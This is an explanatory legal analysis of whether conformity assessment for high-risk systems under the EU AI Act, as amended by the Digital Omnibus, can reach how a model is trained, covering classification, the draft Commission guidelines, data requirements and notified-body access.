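# Can high-risk conformity assessment under the EU AI Act reach the making of a model?

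## What does the EU AI Act regulate: the model, the system or its use?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies in stages until August 2028, and binds any company that offers AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes it as product safety legislation at heart. Makers of toys, cars and medical devices already had to meet EU safety rules before selling their products, and the Act extends that approach to AI.

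Product safety law relies on conformity assessment, in which the maker shows before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. For some products, an independent organisation called a notified body has to check. Under the general EU definition, in Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, the requirements may concern a process or a service as well as a product. The AI Act defines conformity assessment more narrowly, as the process of demonstrating that a high-risk AI system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Whether such a procedure can cover how a developer trained the model inside a product depends first on what the law counts as the product.

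### The model and the system

*Article 3* of the Act, which the European Commission reproduces online, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A general-purpose AI model is a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. A general-purpose AI system is an AI system that is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. A large language model is the usual example of a general-purpose model, and a chat assistant built on it is a general-purpose system.

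Article 3 does not define the term "AI model" by itself. As JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* points out, readers have to derive a rough meaning from recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles. In its answers to frequent questions, the European Commission quotes the recital's statement that models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". Under the recital, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

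That is a low threshold. A file of trained parameters on a server is a model, and the same file behind a chat window is part of a system. The Commission reasons the same way about AI agents, which are programs that take in information from their surroundings and act on it. In its view, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will count as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The threshold still matters, because the rules on high-risk AI, including conformity assessment, apply to systems. A model without an interface or other added components falls outside them, however capable it is.

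When a company modifies an AI product, it can be unclear whether it has changed the model or the components around it, and so whose duties the change affects. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) identify this problem in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Many of the model definitions were derivative, and the researchers trace most official wording to OECD texts. For today's neural networks, they propose that the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, while the system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Their proposal has no legal force, but it fits recital 97 well enough.

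Sun and colleagues discuss the Italian data protection authority's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. The authority cited the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but Sun and colleagues note that the data may still have been embedded in the model, which the remedy did not change. The case arose under data protection law and doesn't prove anything about the AI Act, but the same thing could happen under any law that applies its remedies to the system.

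The Act's wording is also a little inconsistent. Article 3 defines training data as data for training an *AI system* by fitting its learnable parameters, although on recital 97's account those parameters belong to the model. Article 10, on data for high-risk systems, refers to the training of AI *models*. Both provisions give some support to the argument that the rules for systems extend to training.

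### Making, releasing and using

A developer first makes a model: it prepares data, trains the model, adjusts it in later rounds of training and tests it. The developer or another company then releases the model, or a system built around it, and people and organisations use the system. The Act attaches most of its duties to release. It generally does not apply to research, testing or development before release, though this rule has limits.

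The Act defines two forms of release. *Placing on the market* means making a system or a general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time, by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, free of charge or for payment. *Putting into service* means supplying a system for first use, either directly to the organisation that will use it or for the provider's own use in the EU. In the Act's sense, a company can put a system into service but not a bare model.

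The *provider* is whoever develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. So a company that commissions software from a contractor and sells it under its own brand is the provider. The *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

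Suppose a developer in California trains a large language model and offers it to European software firms. One firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applications, and a hospital buys the tool. The developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The software firm is the provider of an AI system, and also a "downstream provider", the Act's term for a provider that integrates a model into a system. The hospital is the deployer. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI, so the software firm has to put its tool through a conformity assessment before selling it. Neither the hospital nor the developer has this duty. By the time the assessment takes place, the developer has already finished the model's main training.

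One company can hold several of these roles. If the developer had built and sold the ranking tool itself, it would be the provider of both the model and the system. It would be both provider and deployer if it had built the tool only to screen its own applicants in the EU, because it would have put the system into service for its own use.

The word "deployment" is confusing because it ordinarily covers both release and use. An AI company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to customers, and a bank "deploys" an assistant when its staff start using it. Only the bank is a deployer under the Act, which uses the noun "deployment" without defining it. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, the definition of an AI system mentions adaptiveness "after deployment", and Article 7 lists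 the benefits of a system's deployment among the factors the Commission must weigh before adding a use to the high-risk list. The claim that conformity assessment happens "at deployment" is therefore correct only if "deployment" means release rather than use.

Article 16(f), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 16*, requires the provider to ensure that a high-risk system undergoes the relevant conformity assessment procedure before it goes on the market or into service. Deployers have their own duties when they use the system, and one of these is easy to confuse with conformity assessment. Smuha notes that public authorities using high-risk systems, and anyone using them to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices, must first assess the impact on fundamental rights. That assessment covers a particular organisation's use of the system and does not replace the provider's proof that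 the system meets the requirements.

According to the European Commission, a system may need a new conformity assessment if it undergoes a "substantial modification" after release. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

### Two regimes in one law

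The Act classifies AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, according to *AI Act*, a briefing that the European Parliament's research service last updated on 21 October 2026.

The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mostly by their use. A system can qualify through the product laws listed in Annex I, for instance as a safety component of a medical device, or through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Either way, much depends on the system's *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as shown in the instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials and statements. The wording of sales materials can therefore help determine whether a system is high-risk.

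A general-purpose model has no intended purpose in this sense. Article 3 defines the term only for AI systems, and it defines a general-purpose model by what the model can do, regardless of how it reaches the market. The provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them and reduce the risks they find, among other duties.

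The Act defines conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, so a model provider that met all its duties would still not have gone through one.

| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the Act | Chapter III | Chapter V |
| Ground for regulation | Intended purpose, or role in a regulated product | Generality and capability |
| Main addressee | Provider of the system, with further duties for deployers | Provider of the model |
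| Conformity assessment | Yes, before release | No |
| Supervisor | National authorities, in some cases the AI Office | AI Office |

Much of this split comes from the law's history. The Commission's draft of April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models. According to Smuha, the EU added them during the negotiations in response to the spread of generative AI, especially after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The assessment procedure therefore predates the chapter on models, and its drafters had in mind products with a stated use.

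The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, now also has exclusive competence over many AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, developed the underlying model. Exceptions include systems related to Annex I products. A developer that sells both a model and an assistant built on it will often answer to the AI Office for both, though under two sets of rules.

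### The Digital Omnibus and the current dates

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, made that change of competence by amending the AI Act. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, hosts a copy of the full text as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus did not change the definitions of system, model, provider and deployer. It simplified paperwork for smaller companies and, from 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A system's training is one of the factors that can bring it within the ban.

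Its largest effect was to delay the high-risk rules, which were to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. The technical standards that were to spell out the requirements were not ready. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, one standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

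The Commission had first proposed to start the high-risk rules once it could confirm that standards and other support were available, with an outer limit of 16 months' delay for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I. The final law dropped the condition and made those outer limits the fixed dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the Omnibus into account, now runs as follows:

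- 2 August 2025: the duties of providers of general-purpose models began to apply.
- 2 August 2026: enforcement of those duties began.
- 2 December 2027: the rules for high-risk systems under Annex III begin to apply.
- 2 August 2028: the rules for high-risk systems under Annex I begin to apply.

The Parliament's briefing of 21 October 2026 gives the same dates for the high-risk rules. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

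The postponed parts of Chapter III include the classification rules, the requirements and the provider's duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 16* lists putting a system through a conformity assessment as one of those duties. As of October 2026, the AI Act therefore does not yet require any provider to carry out a conformity assessment, although makers of medical devices and other regulated products must still complete the assessments required by the laws covering those products. For now, any account of how the procedure will treat training has to rely on the Act's text and unfinished standards, because there is no body of completed assessments to test it against.

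Some systems may never go through a conformity assessment. The high-risk rules will cover a system released before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A recruitment tool that goes on sale to private employers in November 2027 can stay on the market without an assessment as long as its design never changes significantly.

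## When does a general-purpose AI product count as high-risk?

Article 6 of the Act determines which systems are high-risk and so need a conformity assessment. A general-purpose product such as a chat assistant can count as high-risk under either the product laws or the list of sensitive uses, depending largely on how its provider describes it.

The fullest official reading of Article 6 is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which runs to 451 numbered paragraphs. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, nevertheless calls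 the draft a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach and reports that national authorities are expected to follow it.

### The product route

Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of those laws, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment of the product, meaning a check by a notified body.

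A system can meet the second condition and be high-risk under the product route even if no outside body ever examines it. Some product laws let the manufacturer choose between assessment by a notified body and its own assessment based on harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, explains in recital 20 that the manufacturer keeps this choice when the product contains a high-risk AI system.

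The Omnibus also tightened the definition of a safety component. The term covers a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. The new wording adds that a component fulfils a safety function where its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. According to recital 7, this excludes systems that the provider intends solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation, and a system does not qualify just because it is part of a regulated product. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists a related new provision, Article 6(1a), which applies from 2 August 2028.

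A chat assistant built into a toy to tell stories has no safety function in this sense. It could still be a safety component if a malfunction would endanger the child, but it is unclear whether a harmful answer would count as a malfunction.

A chat assistant can also be a regulated product in its own right. EU medical device law covers software intended by its maker for diagnosis or treatment, and such software generally needs assessment by a notified body. An assistant marketed to clinics for diagnosis would therefore meet both conditions, although much the same software sold for typing up notes could meet neither.

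High-risk status does not always lead to a conformity assessment under the AI Act. For products in Section B of Annex I, the Act's requirements mostly don't apply directly. The Omnibus moved machinery into that section. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### The list of uses and its exceptions

The other route, in Article 6(2), depends on Annex III. CMS's *EU Commission opens public discussion on draft guidelines* lists its eight areas:

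- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Within each area, the annex names particular uses, and a system has to fit one of them. Under employment, for example, it names recruitment and selection, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Software that books meeting rooms for a personnel department is related to employment but doesn't fit any of the uses. The European Commission's overview of the Act also gives exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. If a system falls under both Annex III and a product law in Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product law.

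Article 6(3) then takes some Annex III systems back out. A system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider has to show that the system does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed;
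- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment that matters to one of the listed uses.

ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives some of the draft's examples, including classifying documents, reorganising information and supplying references to regulations, as long as the system does not assess the specific case or affect the content of the final decision.

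An Annex III system that performs profiling is always high-risk, so it cannot use the exception. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work or reliability. A tool that sorts job applications by file type could use the exception, but a tool that scores the applicants could not, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that under the draft, human involvement in a decision does not by itself keep a system out of the high-risk class. Once a system is high-risk, the provider has to build in human oversight.

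A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasoning before release, and national authorities can ask to see it. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council kept this duty but reduced the information the provider has to enter.

The exceptions suit software with a fixed, limited task, which a general chat assistant rarely has. A recruiter can ask it to put a CV into a standard format, then ask which of two candidates is better. Unless the provider restricts the assistant to the first task, it will have difficulty showing that the assistant does only preparatory work.

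### Why intended purpose decides

Both routes depend on the use that the provider intends. Annex III lists systems "intended to be used" in certain ways, and the product route depends on what the provider intends the component or product to do. Conformity assessment takes place before release, so the law needs a description of the product's use that is available by then. The description also provides a standard for the assessment, since an error rate means little without a statement of what the system is for and which people it will affect. The European Commission notes that intended purpose matters for judging compliance as well as for classification.

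An authority can read and compare the materials that count under the definition of "intended purpose" in Article 3(12), so the provider's private intentions don't determine whether the product is high-risk.

The Act distinguishes intended purpose from *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The provider of a high-risk system has to consider such misuse when managing risks, but a product does not become high-risk merely because some customers will predictably misuse it.

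This scheme works well for a CV-ranking tool but less well for a product marketed as able to do almost anything. The legislators knew that such products might need to meet the high-risk rules. Recital 85 of the Act states that general-purpose AI systems may be high-risk systems by themselves or components of other high-risk systems. Article 75(2), in its 2024 wording, covers general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. If national authorities have sufficient reason to think that such a system breaches the requirements, they must work with the AI Office to evaluate it. This provision would have little point if general-purpose systems could never be high-risk.

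But neither passage explains when a general-purpose system counts as high-risk. Article 75(2) refers to what deployers *can* do with the system, while Annex III refers to what the provider *intends*. Almost any capable assistant can rank job applicants, so if capability were enough, nearly all of them would be high-risk. If the provider had to name a listed use, a company could avoid the rules by never mentioning one.

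### The Commission's answer in paragraph 12

Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, the European Commission starts from everything the provider has written about the system, including its contracts and usage policy. If these materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat the intended purpose as including those uses, which makes the system high-risk. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

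The provider has to describe any limits on use "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not keep a product from counting as high-risk if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning promote those uses.

Saying nothing about high-risk uses therefore counts against the provider. The provider of a capable chat assistant will rarely be able to argue that customers could not foreseeably use it to compare job applicants or comment on a loan application. The assistant's classification will then depend on whether the provider has ruled out such uses everywhere.

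There is a good case for this reading. The definition of intended purpose includes promotional statements, and a company that advertises an assistant for every office task has told its customers that it can be used to choose staff. Under the alternative reading, the maker of a specialised recruitment tool would need a conformity assessment but the maker of an assistant that did the same job, among many others, would not, which would be odd.

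However, the legal objections are fairly serious. Article 3(12) refers to the "specific context and conditions of use", and a slogan claiming that a product does everything specifies neither. Paragraph 12 also relies on foreseeability, although two paragraphs earlier the Commission distinguishes intended use from foreseeable misuse. The Commission could reply that it uses foreseeability only to interpret a description that is already broad, and that this would not make a product high-risk if its provider clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses. That seems right for products whose providers advertise their breadth, but it is less convincing when a provider describes its product in neutral terms and never mentions recruitment or credit.

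If an assistant's intended purpose includes every high-risk use that the provider has not excluded, the provider would have to show that the assistant meets the requirements for uses such as marking exams, scoring borrowers and assessing asylum claims. Few companies would want to attempt this for a general product, so paragraph 12 may lead them to exclude high-risk uses more carefully without leading to many more assessments. Customers who wanted an excluded use would then have to buy a specialised product or take on the legal responsibility themselves.

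### The draft is not yet final

The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a post by a compliance vendor, reports that the original closing date was 23 June and that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. According to Legal 500, the Commission had not adopted one as of 20 November 2026, so paragraph 12 could still change.

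While the consultation on the draft was open, the law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warned that the Commission reads the third-party assessment test for products broadly, so that it covers more systems than companies may have assumed, and that the Article 6(3) exceptions could be narrower than many providers anticipate. Both provisions affect ordinary business software as much as chat assistants. The Omnibus became law after the draft came out, so the final guidelines will have to apply the amended definition of a safety component.

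### When a customer changes the purpose

A provider that excludes high-risk uses does not prevent them. Article 25(1) deals with companies further down the chain and makes them providers, with the provider's duties, in three situations:

- A company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. Contracts may allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that is already on the market, and the system remains high-risk.
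- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk. This expressly includes general-purpose AI systems.

The last of these matters most for chat assistants. It also bears on paragraph 12, which presupposes that some general-purpose systems reach the market without being high-risk. Under the Commission's reading, this is possible only if providers can realistically write exclusions that authorities will accept.

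Suppose a staffing agency buys an AI office assistant whose maker has ruled out its use in recruitment. The agency adds its own instructions and a scoring form, then offers the result to employers as a tool for ranking applicants. Because the agency has changed the assistant's purpose, it is now the provider of a high-risk system and must put the tool through a conformity assessment. The original maker must give the agency some information and assistance, under conditions that the Omnibus has revised.

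The answer is less clear when an employer makes no product at all. A personnel manager might paste 200 applications into the same assistant and ask for the best ten. On one view, the employer has changed the system's intended purpose and become a provider. The European Commission warns deployers, among others, about Article 25(1), and if such use did not count, nobody would ever assess the system for it. On the other view, intended purpose means what the *provider* intends, so an employer that ignores the instructions has misused the system without changing its purpose. A company with one careless manager also does not much resemble a manufacturer. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should explain in more detail when the three situations arise.

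### One assistant, three descriptions

Suppose a company trains a large language model, builds a chat assistant on it and sells the assistant in three versions. All three use the same model, interface and settings, and differ only in their descriptions.

| Version | What the company tells customers | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Office version | The assistant drafts letters, summarises reports and translates. All materials exclude the Annex III uses and medical diagnosis in concrete terms. | Not high-risk |
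| Recruitment version | The assistant reads job applications and ranks the candidates. | High-risk |
| All-purpose version | The assistant helps with every task in the business. Only the terms of service forbid high-risk uses, and the website shows a manager using it to shortlist applicants. | High-risk under the draft guidelines |

The office version is not high-risk because the company has described a limited set of tasks and has kept to that description on its website, in its instructions and in its contracts. Paragraph 12 is about how the provider presents the product, so it does not require the assistant to refuse requests to rank applicants. Other parts of the Act still apply to the office version. Since 2 August 2026, for instance, users must know when they are dealing with an AI system.

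The recruitment version is the simple case, because the company has named a use listed in Annex III. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply, since ranking people on the basis of their personal data is profiling. If the company first releases this version after the Annex III rules start to apply, it will need a conformity assessment before the release.

The ban in the all-purpose version's terms of service fails because the shortlisting story on the website promotes the use that the terms forbid. Deleting the story and the ban would not help, because the company would then be describing the product broadly without excluding any use.

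The case is harder if the company deletes only the story, which leaves neutral marketing, a broad description and a ban that appears only in the terms. Read strictly, paragraph 12 still makes the assistant high-risk, because the exclusion is not consistent across all the materials. But the sentence on terms of service applies to companies whose presentation provides for or promotes high-risk uses, and this company's presentation arguably no longer does. Many real products are probably in this position, so this is where the final guidelines most need to be clearer.

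All three versions contain the same model, and its status does not change, because Article 6 classifies only systems. Suppose the company also sells software firms access to the model alone through an API, which recital 97 lists as one way of placing a model on the market. Even if the company recommended the model for ranking job applicants, the model would not be high-risk. A software firm that followed the recommendation and sold a ranking tool would have to assess a product whose main component another company had trained.

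## What does a conformity assessment check, and how much of it concerns training?

For a conformity assessment, the provider of a high-risk system gathers its evidence in a technical file and sets up a quality management system, then either checks its own work or applies to a notified body. If the result is positive, the provider signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which manufacturers also put on toys and phone chargers to state that they meet EU law. Much of the assessment concerns the finished system, and the several parts that cover training deal far more with the data than with the method.

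### The requirements for the system

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance, both at suitable points during development and before release. Some of this work happens during training. If a system for reading X-rays misses fractures in elderly patients because its training data included too few of their X-rays, the obvious remedy is to train it on more of them.

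Article 10, on data, sets the Act's most direct requirements for training. In the amended wording, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a provider whose system relies on model training must use training, validation and testing data sets that meet several quality criteria. Developers use validation data to adjust the training and check that the model has not merely memorised its examples. Testing data provide an independent evaluation before release.

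Under these criteria, the provider has to know where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. It has to manage labelling and cleaning, state what it assumes the data measure, and judge whether it has enough data. It must also look for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and act on those it finds. The data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. CMS notes that the provider's data practices have to suit the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the place and setting where the system will be used. For a system that involves no model training, such as one built from hand-written rules, the criteria apply only to the testing data.

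Checking for bias can require sensitive data. A provider can't tell whether a system makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another without knowing who belongs to which, and data protection law restricts the use of such information. The Omnibus replaced the Article 10 rule on this with a wider one in a new Article 4a. The provider of a high-risk system may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must prevent other parties from accessing the data, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

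Articles 11 to 14 require a technical file, automatic logs, instructions for use, and a design that lets people oversee the system. Apart from the technical file, these requirements mostly concern the system's use, though the instructions must include information about the training data where appropriate.

Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity rules cover attacks on training, such as "data poisoning" (tampering with the training data) and "model poisoning" (tampering with pre-trained components). Under the Omnibus, a system counts as meeting these cybersecurity rules if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Any examination of the provider's defences may then take place under the Cyber Resilience Act.

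### The quality management system and the technical file

A quality management system is a documented set of policies and procedures for running an organisation. Article 17 requires one from every provider of a high-risk system, and both assessment procedures in the Act check it. The quality management system must cover design and development, tests before, during and after development, and every operation on data before release, from acquisition and labelling to filtering and storage. A provider may scale the procedures to its size, as long as they remain rigorous enough for compliance.

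Annex IV lists the contents of the technical file. On training, the provider has to describe:

- the methods and steps of development, including any pre-trained systems or tools from other companies;
- the main design choices, and what the provider designed the system to optimise for;
- the training methods and techniques;
- the origin, scope and main characteristics of the training data, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them;
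- the computing resources used to develop, train, test and validate the system.

The provider has to state its computing resources, but nothing in Articles 8 to 15 limits them or prescribes a training method. An assessor can therefore object if the entry is missing, but cannot reject a system because the provider used a great deal of computing power or an unusual algorithm, unless this led to a breach of one of the requirements. By contrast, Article 10 sets criteria that the data have to meet.

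Smaller companies can supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. How much these companies have to write about training will depend on that form.

| Element | What it covers in training | Can a provider fail on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Risks that come from training; tests during development | Yes, if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
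| Article 10 | Origin, preparation, bias and representativeness of the data | Yes |
| Article 15 | Protection against tampering with data and pre-trained components | Yes |
| Article 17 | Procedures for development, testing and data management | Yes, if they are missing or inadequate |
| Annex IV | Description of methods, data and computing resources | Only if the description is missing or inadequate |

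### Who carries out the assessment

Most providers of Annex III systems will assess themselves. Article 43(2) prescribes this self-assessment, set out in Annex VI, for every area except biometrics, so it covers recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The compliance vendor Standard Intelligence summarises its three parts. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical file against the requirements, and verifies that its design and development process and its plans for monitoring the system after release match the file. A provider that documented one way of cleaning its data but used another would fail the third part.

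In a general paper on conformity assessment, the European Commission writes that self-assessment may suit products of low risk and complexity. Yet the Act makes it the normal procedure for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to Recital 125, this is because existing certifiers had their experience in product safety, and the legislators wanted to limit outside assessment of systems outside that field, at least in an initial phase. As a result, nobody outside the company has to look at a recruitment tool's training data before the tool goes on sale, though an authority can demand access to the data later.

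Biometric systems are the exception within Annex III. Under Article 43(1), the provider may either do its own check or use a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt in their place. If neither exists, or the provider has applied the standards only in part, it must use a notified body under Annex VII.

For products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys, the provider follows the procedure in the product law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. The 2024 text already extended Annex VII's provisions on data sets, tests and model parameters to these products. The Omnibus increased scrutiny of their development by amending Article 43(3) to add an assessment of the quality management system and later surveillance of it. However, by 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt rules specifying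 where AI Act requirements can be limited because a product law gives equal or better protection.

Where a product law lets the manufacturer assess itself, it may do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. This condition is not easy to reconcile with the free choice of procedure that the Omnibus otherwise preserves. A plausible reading is that the manufacturer doesn't lose the option of self-assessment merely because its product contains high-risk AI, but can lose it if the standards are missing.

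The AI Office is responsible for pre-release assessment in only one case. Under the new Article 75(1e), it is responsible for third-party assessments of the systems in its exclusive competence. These assessments still examine the system, and the Commission has to entrust them to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. Among systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, this will mainly concern biometrics, because there is an exception for Annex I products.

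The last steps are the same on every route. The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and attaches the CE mark, in digital form if the product is only digital. It must also register most Annex III systems in the EU database.

### The state of the standards

For biometrics, the choice of route depends on standards that are mostly unfinished. EN 18286, on quality management, is the only finished standard that supports the high-risk rules. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication later that month. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, and according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, it brings a presumption of conformity with Article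 17.

The draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, concerns training, at least as a matter of procedure. Its table of contents includes clauses on design and development, verification and validation, and data management. But a company can have an orderly procedure for managing data and still train on poor data. Two other standards are to cover the data itself, one on the quality and governance of data sets (prEN 18284) and one on bias (prEN 18283). *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's public standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists both as still in development in July 2026, along with standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity, and a framework for conformity assessment. None of these had come out by October.

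No provider can therefore yet rely on a harmonised standard for any of Articles 9 to 15. If that is still true on 2 December 2027, and the Commission has not adopted common specifications, every newly released biometric system will need an outside assessment. Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on a further extension of the dates. Completing the standards would make the criteria for training data more precise. It would also let providers that apply the standards in full assess their own systems in biometrics, the only Annex III area with outside assessment.

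To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC allow a draft to skip the final vote if the earlier round of consultation goes well (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Comments from that round then wait for the next version, so the first edition may contain faults that commenters have already pointed out. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary. Outsiders also have difficulty following the process. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed.

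### What a notified body can see

*Annex VII* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, sets out the notified body's work in detail. The provider applies for an assessment of its quality management system and of the technical file for the AI system it intends to release. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17, then examines the file. During that examination, its access to the results of training increases in stages.

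The notified body can have full access to the training, validation and testing data sets, where relevant and as far as its task requires. The provider may give this access remotely, for instance through an API, an interface that lets one program query another. The notified body can also demand further evidence or tests, and if the provider's own tests don't satisfy it, it has to carry out adequate tests itself. It can obtain "the training and trained models of the AI system, including its relevant parameters" only if this is necessary for the assessment and it has exhausted all other reasonable means, which have proved insufficient. It has to give reasons for the request, and the law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies.

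This order protects the provider's most valuable secret, but it also follows from the requirements. Article 10 sets criteria for data, so an assessor who opens the data sets knows what to look for, whereas no article sets criteria for parameters, which are long lists of numbers that mean little without further tests.

Annex VII does not mention training code, training logs or the intermediate versions of a model that developers save during training. A notified body could probably request them as further evidence if they are relevant to one of the requirements. The Act doesn't define the phrase "training and trained models", which may also cover intermediate versions.

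Access to data will also raise difficulties. Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, writes in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that assessors need access to manufacturers' data sets in a form that complies with data protection law. They may also need independent, well-documented data for additional tests. Article 4a creates a further problem, which the legislators may not have intended. It forbids other parties to access the sensitive data that a provider used to check for bias, and it requires the provider to delete the data afterwards. Read literally, the ban covers notified bodies, and the data may no longer exist by the time a notified body begins its assessment. It would then have to rely on the provider's records and its own tests.

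A successful application ends with a renewable certificate, valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products. The notified body then audits the quality management system periodically, and the provider must let it into the premises where design, development and testing take place. An auditor might therefore visit while the company is training its next model, and would check whether the company follows its approved procedures. Annex VII gives no power to stop the training run.

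### When the training data fail

A provider that has left something out of the instructions can add it and apply again. But if the system fails because of its training data, point 4.6 of Annex VII requires the provider to retrain it before reapplying, and the notified body must explain in its refusal what was wrong with the data. Article 43(3) applies the same rule to products in Section A of Annex I.

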